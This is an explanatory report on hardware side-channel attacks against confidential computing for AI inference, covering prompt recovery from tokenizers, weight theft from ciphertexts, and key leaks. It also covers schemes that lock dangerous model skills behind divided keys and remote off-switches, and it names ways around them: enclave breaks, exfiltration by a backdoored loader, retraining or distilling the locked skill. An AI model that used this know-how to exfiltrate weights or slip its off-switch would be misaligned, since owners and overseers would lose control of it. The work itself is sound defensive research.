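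### A table lookup that reveals its secret

Suppose a program uses a secret number between 0 and 255 to look up an entry in a table of 256 four-byte entries. Processors move data between memory and cache in lines of 64 bytes, so the table fills 16 lines of 16 entries each. If the secret is 200, the program reads the line with entries 192 to 207. Someone who sees only which line the program read can narrow the secret from 256 possible values to 16.

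Some older AES software looks up a table at the position given by a byte of the plaintext XORed with a byte of the key. An attacker who knows the plaintext byte and sees which part of the table is read learns half the bits of the key byte. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used this well-known weakness to measure how precisely a host can watch a CVM on Intel TDX. Their best method succeeded every time with 100 encryptions for each plaintext value, in 89 milliseconds. OpenSSL disables this version of AES by default, so the test was a benchmark, not an attack on current software.

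### What the host sees under Intel TDX

Intel tried to make this kind of observation harder. On TDX the host cannot edit a CVM's page tables, because Intel's trusted module manages them. But the host can ask the module to block part of the CVM's memory temporarily, which it needs to do when it swaps memory out or moves the CVM to another server. TDXRay uses that feature for tracing:

1. The host blocks a page that it wants to watch.
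2. When the CVM tries to use the page, the processor interrupts it and the host learns which page it needed.
3. The host unblocks that page, blocks another one that the CVM will need shortly afterwards, and lets the CVM continue.
4. When the CVM stops at the second page, the host checks which of the first page's 64 cache lines the CVM has used.

The last step relies on a side effect of reading a CVM's memory from the host. The host gets only a fixed pattern, but the read takes longer if the CVM has recently used that line of memory. The processor cannot cache one line under two encryption keys at once, so it first has to remove the CVM's copy. The delay also shows whether the CVM read the line or wrote to it. Hornetz and colleagues found this on all three generations of Xeon processor they tested. Their tool's default method needs no timing because it uses a special type of memory transaction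 that fails if the CVM's data is in the cache.

### Recovering prompts from the tokenizer

A language model works on numbered tokens, so a program called a tokenizer first converts the user's text into them. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a vocabulary, which the inference program llama.cpp stores as a hash table. A public formula assigns each piece to a numbered bucket, and the tokenizer checks the bucket's entries in order until it finds a match.

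In one example from the TDXRay paper, "Hello" is in bucket 2,813, where "PAINT" comes first. The tokenizer reads the entry for "PAINT", then the one for "Hello", and stops. A host that knows where the entries are can see both reads and infer that the text was "Hello". The same cache line also holds part of an entry for "fection", but the host can rule it out because it is in a different bucket.

The host first has to find the entries. Hornetz and colleagues sent the model prompts that repeated one token, then prompts with twice as many copies of it, and looked for a page whose use doubled. Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens occupied 2,175 pages, and locating them all took about six hours. Once the host has these locations, it needs to observe each user's prompt only once. The locations stay valid until the program restarts.

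The researchers tested the attack on 500 single-sentence questions and 500 invented customer profiles. The tokenizer also tries many fragments that are not in the final prompt, so for the questions, the researchers used another language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick the original text out of the trace.

| Result | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
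| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles that gave up the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles that gave up all the credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds on average for Llama and 346 for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay. A confidential GPU would not prevent the attack, because tokenization normally runs on the CPU. The attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, not its weights, and the vocabulary is usually public for models built on open ones. A developer with a private vocabulary would be safe from the attack in this form.

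The experiment was simpler than a commercial service. The CVM had one processor core and ran a program written for the test. A busy server tokenizes many users' prompts on several cores at once, which should make the traces harder to separate, but this is not a reliable defence.

The model's answers are probably exposed too. llama.cpp turns each token back into text by reading an array at the position given by the token's number, the table lookup described at the start of this section. Hornetz and colleagues expect that a host could identify each token from this lookup, but did not test it.

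### SNPeek on AMD

On AMD's SEV-SNP, the host can directly make a CVM's pages unavailable. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that records page accesses, cache lines, performance counters and changes in ciphertext, then trains a classifier to guess the secret from them. The researchers tested it on three privacy applications but not on an AI model. However, it tracks pages and cache lines at the same resolution as TDXRay, so an attack on a tokenizer would probably work on AMD as well.

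One application collects web addresses from many devices and is meant to reveal only the common ones. The attacker submits 99 copies of one address and waits for the victim to submit one. If the victim's address is different, the program has two entries to process instead of one, so its main loop runs one more time. The classifier could distinguish the two cases every time.

In another test, a malicious program ran inside the CVM with no permission to send data out. To leak each byte, it changed one of the 256 blocks in a page of memory, and the host noted which block's ciphertext changed. This method transmitted 497 kilobits per second without errors. At that speed, a backdoored model loader could leak a 256-bit decryption key in about half a millisecond, while 200 gigabytes of weights would take 37 days. Ciphertext Hiding would block this version, but Zhang and colleagues also built a working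 version that signals through the choice of page.

### HyperTheft: copying a model from its ciphertexts

Weights are harder to steal by observation than prompts because the weights stay the same while a model runs, and matrix multiplication reads all of them in the same order whatever their values. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead watched the encrypted intermediate results that the model writes to memory. Because AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, the host can see when two successive writes to an address hold the same value, and the pattern of repeats depends partly on the weights.

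The pattern contains too little information to work out each weight, so Yuan and colleagues trained a separate network to read the pattern and generate weights for a new, usually smaller model that does the same job. The attacker trains this generator on their own models and needs to know only what kind of input the victim's model takes and whether it outputs a category or a number. They don't need to query the victim's model, and if it chooses between two categories, they need to observe it running only once.

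| Protected models | Task | Original accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, ResNet | Two kinds of chest X-ray | 90–95% | 83–89% |
| LeNet, ResNet, ViT | Two handwritten digits | 94–98% | 84–97% |
| LeNet, ResNet, ViT | Two kinds of CIFAR-10 image | 90–95% | 77–88% |
| ResNet | Ten kinds of ImageNet image, one copy | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ResNet | The same, by majority vote of 21 copies | 90–95% | 91–94% |

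These are small tasks. Guessing would score 50% on the two-way ones, and the ImageNet task used only ten of the full test's 1,000 categories. For ViT, the largest model, the enclave protected only the attention layers, so the attack had to recover only those. Yuan and colleagues also simulated most of the traces, because the tool for recording them did not yet support current AMD firmware. They tested no language models, and a generator for a frontier model would have to output hundreds of billions of weights. HyperTheft is therefore a greater concern for owners of small, specialised models than for frontier developers.

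Ciphertext Hiding stops the host's software from reading the ciphertexts on AMD chips that have it turned on, and Intel TDX never allowed the host's software to read them. An interposer can still read the ciphertexts that cross the memory bus. The TEE.fail device recorded only one of 16 memory channels, but that might not be much of an obstacle, since HyperTheft still worked when it missed 63 of every 64 writes. Nobody appears to have combined the device with HyperTheft. *Cipher Steal* (2025) showed that the same ciphertext patterns can also expose a network's inputs.

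### Single-stepping, counters and power

A host that interrupts a CVM after every instruction gets a much finer trace. *DNN Latency Sequencing* describes using such a trace to recover the number and types of layers in models in SGX enclaves. Intel added a defence against single-stepping to TDX, but *TDXploit* reported bypassing it with over 99.99% accuracy. Hornetz and colleagues reported a delay of about 3.7 milliseconds per step, so tracing a million instructions would take about an hour. Tracing at this speed is practical for a short routine that handles a key, but not for a whole run of a large model. Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw.

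Performance counters also leak information. *CounterSEVeillance* (2025) found that SEV-SNP exposed 228 types of counter events to the hypervisor, enough to follow a program instruction by instruction.

Power measurements can reveal keys. AMD (2026) acknowledged PowerHooK, an attack from Graz University of Technology that extracts bytes of an AES key through the processor's built-in power meter. The attacker amplifies a faint signal by making the processor speculatively run the same piece of the victim's code many times. AMD's remedy is a setting that stops the hypervisor from reading the meter. Weights are a less promising target than keys, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than people assume.

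### Little evidence on confidential GPUs

Very little published research tests what a GPU leaks in confidential mode. The main exception is Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100, which found leaks through command headers and transfer times. *NVBleed* (2025) covers leaks through the links between NVIDIA GPUs, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) covers leaks through host memory that several GPUs share. These channels may not reveal anything useful when a GPU is in confidential mode.

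The shortage of published attacks on confidential GPUs is weak evidence that they are safe. Forough and colleagues report that nobody has systematically studied leaks in enclaves from attention, the KV cache (stored results for earlier tokens) or speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. The number of correct guesses depends on the text, so the timing of the output does too.

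### Who is harmed by which leak

| What leaks | Best evidence | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | TDXRay, on an unmodified tokenizer library | The user |
| Answers | Expected by the TDXRay team but untested | The user |
| Length and timing of answers | The host handles all the CVM's network traffic | The user, usually slightly |
| Architecture | Attacks on SGX | The owner, unless the design is public |
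| Weights | HyperTheft, on small models | The owner |
| Decryption keys | PowerHooK, on AMD | The owner, and the user if the key protects their data |

In the bank example, the bank would learn nothing new from TDXRay, because it both runs the server and writes the prompts. The developer's main worry there is when the CVM decrypts the weights, since a stolen data key exposes the whole model. For someone who sends medical questions to a model in the cloud, the tokenizer is the bigger danger. Splitting the model's key protects neither of them once the holders of its shares have released them.

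### The chip makers' advice

Intel and AMD both leave it to software developers to prevent these leaks. Intel wrote in its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), named after the paper, that software inside the enclave can mitigate the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD classed the techniques in both papers as known and out of scope in its bulletins *SNPeek* (2026) and *TDXRay* (2026). It recommended using constant-time algorithms and avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets.

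AMD also pointed to two features of its Zen 5 processors, Ciphertext Hiding and a way to hide performance counters from the host. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that KVM supported neither, although it had accepted the patches for Ciphertext Hiding in September. Neither feature hides which pages and cache lines a CVM uses.

Constant-time code runs the same instructions and touches the same addresses whatever the secret is. In the 256-entry table, the program could read every entry and use arithmetic to keep only the one it needs. The host would then see the same 16 lines each time, but each lookup would take 256 reads instead of one.

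### Following the advice in an inference program

Most of a model's arithmetic already meets this standard, because matrix multiplication follows a fixed pattern. The difficulties are in the code around it.

Hornetz and colleagues tried an oblivious map, a data structure that makes different lookups look alike without the waste of reading all 128,256 vocabulary entries each time. A lookup took 52 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary hash table, but still only microseconds per token. For a short prompt, the model's own running time is far longer. The delay could matter for very long documents, since a million lookups would take five seconds at an assumed 5 microseconds each. The team measured only the lookups, on a desktop processor, so the slowdown in a complete inference server is still unknown.

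The arithmetic has exceptions too. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that popular machine-learning frameworks contain activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, whose memory accesses depend on their input. The paper uses these accesses to recover weights. A made-up neuron shows how that is possible. It computes w × x + b from an input x, and its activation function uses different pages of code for results below 0, from 0 to 6, and above 6. An attacker who slowly raises x sees the page change at x = 2 and again at x = 5:

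2w + b = 0 and 5w + b = 6, so w = 2 and b = −4

A developer can rewrite such a function once someone has found it, but an inference server also depends on libraries that other people maintain and update.

The length of an answer is harder to hide, because the model stops generating tokens when the answer is complete. Padding every answer to 2,048 tokens would hide the length completely, but a service whose typical answer has 256 tokens would send eight times as much. Rounding up to the next power of two would at most double the length, and the host would learn only the approximate length.

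Code written to hide which data it uses can still leak information if the hardware lets an attacker watch ciphertexts change. Zhang and colleagues tested a database program that scans every record in constant time to hide which one the user wants. They trained a classifier to tell two sequences of requests apart. Using page accesses alone, it did barely better than guessing. When it also used changes in the ciphertexts, it was right about 90% of the time. A more efficient method that Signal designed for SGX also leaked on AMD hardware, though this doesn't show a flaw in Signal's own service, which uses different hardware.

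Zhang and colleagues call it impractical to rely on software alone. They partly protected the web-address program by adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average, to disguise how often the main loop ran. This worked for that loop, but the memory pages used by an earlier part of the program still revealed the address.

The chip makers' advice is practical for a tokenizer, and developers should follow it there. Applying it to everything in a large inference program would mean auditing the whole program again after each update, and some leaks would remain. Hornetz and colleagues want Intel to let customers forbid the host from blocking sensitive pages. They also want Intel to change the cache so that a host's read no longer disturbs the CVM's copy, which requires new processors.

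## Locking one capability of a model behind a divided key

In the systems described so far, whoever unlocks a model gets everything it can do. A developer might prefer to lock only a dangerous skill, such as advanced virology, and let most customers use the rest of the model. If the skill were stored in its own file, the developer could encrypt that file and divide the key so that nobody could unlock the file alone.

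Developers usually restrict such skills by training models to refuse harmful requests and by screening inputs and outputs. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a user who gets around the refusals can still reach it. Leaving virology out of the training data avoids this, but a developer who also wanted a version for vaccine researchers would have to train a second model.

### Training a skill into its own module

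In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get many versions of a model from one training run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. GRAM adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each restricted subject. These extra blocks together form the subject's module. With four subjects, a layer's output is

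output = core(h) + m₁ virology(h) + m₂ cyber(h) + m₃ nuclear(h) + m₄ Lisp(h)

where h is the input to the blocks and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is the ordinary MLP, which is always on.

Training works by changing a model's weights slightly after each batch of text to improve its predictions. GRAM controls which weights each batch can change:

- On a batch of virology text, the model predicts with the core and the virology module. The module always learns from the batch, while the shared weights (the core and everything else outside the modules) learn from only some of these batches.
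- On a batch of general text, the shared weights always learn. Some of the time, the software also turns on a random module, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.

Virology knowledge therefore builds up mostly in the virology module. The developer can remove the skill by deleting the module or setting its m to 0.

If the shared weights learn from specialist text more often, the model gets better at the subject but keeps more of that knowledge after the module is removed. In the main test on realistic data, the shared weights learned from half of the specialist batches. A developer who wanted a strong lock might choose a lower share and accept a somewhat weaker model.

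### How well removal works

Roland and colleagues score a model by comparing it with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A model scores 1 if it predicts text on a subject as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 if it predicts as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

They first trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million children's stories, with four of the 48 topics in modules. One test story began with a strange whirring sound outside a boy's home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the "Alien Encounters" module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

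The table compares GRAM with data filtering and with MaxEnt, an "unlearning" method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. For the last column, the researchers tried to restore each removed topic by training the model briefly on 128 stories about it.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with five separate models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
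| GRAM, with one model | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics are high because a model can predict much of a story about aliens from what it learned in other stories. GRAM worked about as well as never training the model on the topic, while a little training almost completely undid MaxEnt.

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, used as a stand-in for a company's private code. Each subject had a module of 49.2 million parameters. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, and it used a fifth of the training compute that five filtered models needed.

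The four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations. Turning on all four left the model as good at virology as turning on the virology module alone, whereas adding together several LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights trained after the main run) made the model worse at every subject. Each module could therefore have its own key, and a customer could unlock two at once.

GRAM also handled unlabelled data better than filtering did. Researchers tested both on a 400-million-parameter model after removing the labels from half the training text. Filtering let unlabelled specialist text into the general data, and the model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 under GRAM. This matters because real training data is rarely well labelled, and anything the shared weights learn from a virology paper that the labelling missed can be used without the key.

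### What the tests leave open

Roland and colleagues tried to recover a removed skill from the 800M model by training it on about 0.5 million tokens of the missing subject for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. But they describe this as a test against a limited adversary, and expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly recover a skill even from a filtered model.

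They repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on a removed subject and recovered less of it under attack. The lower recovery is partly due to the test's design, because the attacker always had 0.5 million tokens, equal to about 22% of the smallest model's training text on the subject but only 0.2% of the largest model's. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

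These scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A frontier model might therefore be dangerously good at virology even with its virology module locked.

The paper lists other limits. Some dangerous skills may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them. Nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do a harmful task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

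### Hiding a skill in a model that everyone can download

A developer can easily withhold a skill that is kept in a separate module. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) instead proposes a "tiered language model", in which the published weights contain the private skill and the developer withholds only the instructions for using it.

The secret key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges two MLP neurons or two attention heads in different layers, and together the swaps affect about 5% of the weights. Without the key, the model works as an ordinary public model. Applying the swaps rearranges the same weights into a different model that has the extra skill.

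Rearranging an existing model this way would break it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. The developer then trains the swappable weights on private data in the secret arrangement, with a penalty for changing the public model's answers. The method can add as little as 5% to the cost of training.

El Feghali and colleagues tested models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In the larger model, the secret arrangement learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens, while the public arrangement's Spanish did not improve. In the smaller model, the secret arrangement memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly, while the public arrangement could recall none of them. The larger model's key takes up about 13 kilobytes.

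They then attacked the smaller model by training its public arrangement on half of the biographies, which revealed nothing about the other half. This is a weak test for a skill like virology, because the invented biographies are unrelated to one another, whereas someone who studies half of the virology literature learns a good deal about the rest.

In another attack, the model recalled almost nothing until more than 90% of the correct swaps were applied. A developer dividing this key should still use a proper secret-sharing scheme rather than give each holder some of the swaps, because a thief with a large part of the list would have fewer swaps left to find, even if the model did not yet work.

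El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof and did not test a structured search for the missing swaps. The private training also leaves a partly detectable pattern in the weights. Several schemes for scrambling weights on phones and other devices did well in their designers' tests before other researchers broke them, which is a reason for caution.

A leaked key would also do lasting damage, because anyone who had downloaded the model could use the key, and the developer could not change the swaps in those copies. Encrypting a GRAM module has the same problem if the developer publishes the encrypted file. If the developer gives the file only to approved customers, a thief needs both the key and the file.

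### An illustration: a virology module with three key holders

The illustrative design below adds a divided key and an enclave to Roland and colleagues' method. They do not propose encrypting GRAM's modules.

In the 800M model, the virology module has two matrices of 1,600 by 640 numbers in each of 24 layers:

2 × 1,600 × 640 × 24 ≈ 49.2 million parameters

At two bytes per parameter, the file is about 98 megabytes. The lock would work as follows:

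1. The developer encrypts the module with a random 256-bit key and distributes the rest of the model without it.
2. The developer divides the key with Shamir's scheme, so that any two of three shares can recover it. The developer keeps one share and gives the others to an outside evaluator and a public body, such as a health agency. It then destroys the whole key and all unencrypted copies of the module.
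3. A vaccine laboratory asks to use the module. Its server starts an approved loader in a CVM with a confidential GPU and produces attestation reports.
4. Two holders each check the reports and the reason for the request. Each encrypts their share with the CVM's public key.
5. The CVM combines the shares, decrypts the module and loads it with the rest of the model. It erases the key and the module when the agreed period ends.

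The whole model has to run on the protected machine. The module exchanges data with the core at every layer, so a host that ran the core on an ordinary GPU could record the module's inputs and outputs and train a replacement on them.

A developer that ran the model only on its own servers could turn the module on for approved accounts without a divided key. The divided key would add protection against the developer's own staff and let an approved customer run the model elsewhere.

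| Attacker | What they can get | Does dividing the key help? |
|---|---|---|
| One corrupt holder | One share, which gives no information about the key | Yes |
| Two colluding holders | The whole key | No |
| Hostile host, before release | The encrypted module | Yes, because bribing one holder is not enough |
| Hostile host, after release | The decrypted module, if the host can break the enclave | No |
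| Someone with a forged attestation report | A share from every holder who relies on the report | Only if the holders make different checks |
| Someone who retrains the skill | Much of the skill, without the module | No |

#### Corrupt holders

The developer differs from the other holders because it trained the module and had it in unencrypted form. A dishonest employee could have kept a copy, or an earlier version saved during training. The other holders cannot prove that no copy exists. They could ask the developer to train the module inside attested machines, which would give them some evidence of where the unencrypted weights had been.

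Two colluding holders can combine their shares on a laptop and decrypt any copy of the file without an enclave. Requiring all three shares would stop them but give each holder a veto. Collusion is more likely if the developer pays the evaluator and can threaten to end the contract.

#### A hostile host or a forged report

A dishonest vaccine laboratory could wait for a legitimate release of the key shares and then use a device like DDRop to read the module in the CVM's memory. An attacker with a forged attestation report could get the shares directly, as in the bank example.

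If the evaluator verified the report and the public body visited to confirm which server the laboratory planned to use, an outsider with a stolen attestation key would fail, but the laboratory's staff might still pass both checks.

The module's small size makes it easier to steal. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte model takes 93 days to copy, while this module takes 13 minutes. GRAM's modules were about 6 to 7% of the size of the model in the largest tests. If that held for a terabyte model, the module would be about 70 gigabytes and take six and a half days to copy. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect a module much less than they protect a whole model, though the module is of little use to a thief without the core.

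#### Retraining the missing skill

An attacker with the core model can ignore the lock and train the skill back in. As a comparison for GRAM, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general data only, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each specialist subject. At 800 million parameters, the adapters worked about as well as GRAM's modules at restoring the specialist skills. An attacker with the core and the same 40 million training tokens could do the same.

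That much text is 0.25% of the model's training data, so the extra training would take little compute compared with the original run. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, a public library of research. The lock would therefore do little to protect virology in a model that anyone can download. It would better protect a skill that depends on data the attacker cannot get, such as a company's private code or classified research.

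If the core is secret too, an outsider cannot retrain it unless the developer offers retraining as a service. They might instead paste virology papers into a prompt and ask the model to work from them. On the forum LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues had posted their summary, a reader raised a similar objection, asking whether removing knowledge still helps once models can work it out again. Someone replied that it does, because the developer of a closed model can monitor what users paste in and working through millions of tokens costs the attacker more. The first reason does not apply when the attacker runs the model themselves.

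An approved user could also move the skill into the core by asking the unlocked model many questions and training a second copy on its answers. The key holders might limit the number of questions, but that would also limit the laboratory's research.

#### After the module leaks

As with a whole model, the divided key protects the module only while it is locked, and nobody can recall a decrypted copy. The developer could change the core so that the old module no longer works with it, but a thief who had kept the old core could still use the two together.

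The UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking skills of models anyone can download create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### The nearest working system

No source covered here describes a working locked module with several key holders. The nearest working system, AIGovTool, locks a whole model for one owner. The enclave company Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, demonstrated it in 2023.

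The owner, called the custodian, leases a model to a borrower who runs it on their own premises. The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, limit how much the borrower uses the model and be able to turn it off. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how it works:

1. The custodian ships the borrower a server with an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave contains the software that enforces the lease, but no model.
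2. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation report.
3. The custodian checks the report and sends the model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. Before answering each query, the enclave asks the custodian's server whether the user has any queries left. The custodian can grant more.
5. To turn the model off, the custodian shuts down their own server. The enclave then refuses every query.

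The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small model for medical images. The enclave refused queries after a user reached the limit and after the custodian's server went offline.

The locked-module design could use the same kind of off-switch. The loader could require new approvals from two holders each day and erase the module if those approvals did not arrive. The public body and the evaluator could then end a lease by withholding approval, even if the developer wanted it to continue. A laboratory might also lose access if two holders had technical problems on the same day.

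The off-switch works only if the borrower cannot get the weights out of the enclave. The demonstration used a third-generation Intel Xeon, the generation that Battering RAM later broke. That attack requires physical access, which the borrower has. A borrower who copied the weights could run the model on another computer, where neither the query limit nor the off-switch would apply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledged that the system was not necessarily ready for use, citing hardware attacks and the slow performance of Intel's CPUs. But it suggested that a country like the United States might build on the idea to lease advanced models to its allies.

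The security company Quarkslab audited BlindAI, the software on which AIGovTool is based, and found only one low-severity flaw and seven minor weaknesses (Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, 2023). One of the weaknesses was that the software always used zero instead of a fresh nonce when requesting a signed report. The audit did not cover BlindAI's client software, and a clean audit of the code would not rule out a flaw in the processor.

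Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI. Millet's *Mithril Security Summer Update*, which is undated but appears to be from 2024, still described AIGovTool as a proof of concept that ran only on CPUs. The company planned to add GPU support and "multi-party model ownership", which might have brought the tool closer to a divided key. But Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded in April 2025 that the public code had not changed since 30 November 2023.

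*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the switch into the AI chip instead. Thousands of small circuits across the chip would each check for a signed licence, so an attacker would have to disable many of them to use the chip without permission. Copying the weights would not help a borrower get around the switch on that chip, but the borrower could still run the copy on a chip without a switch.
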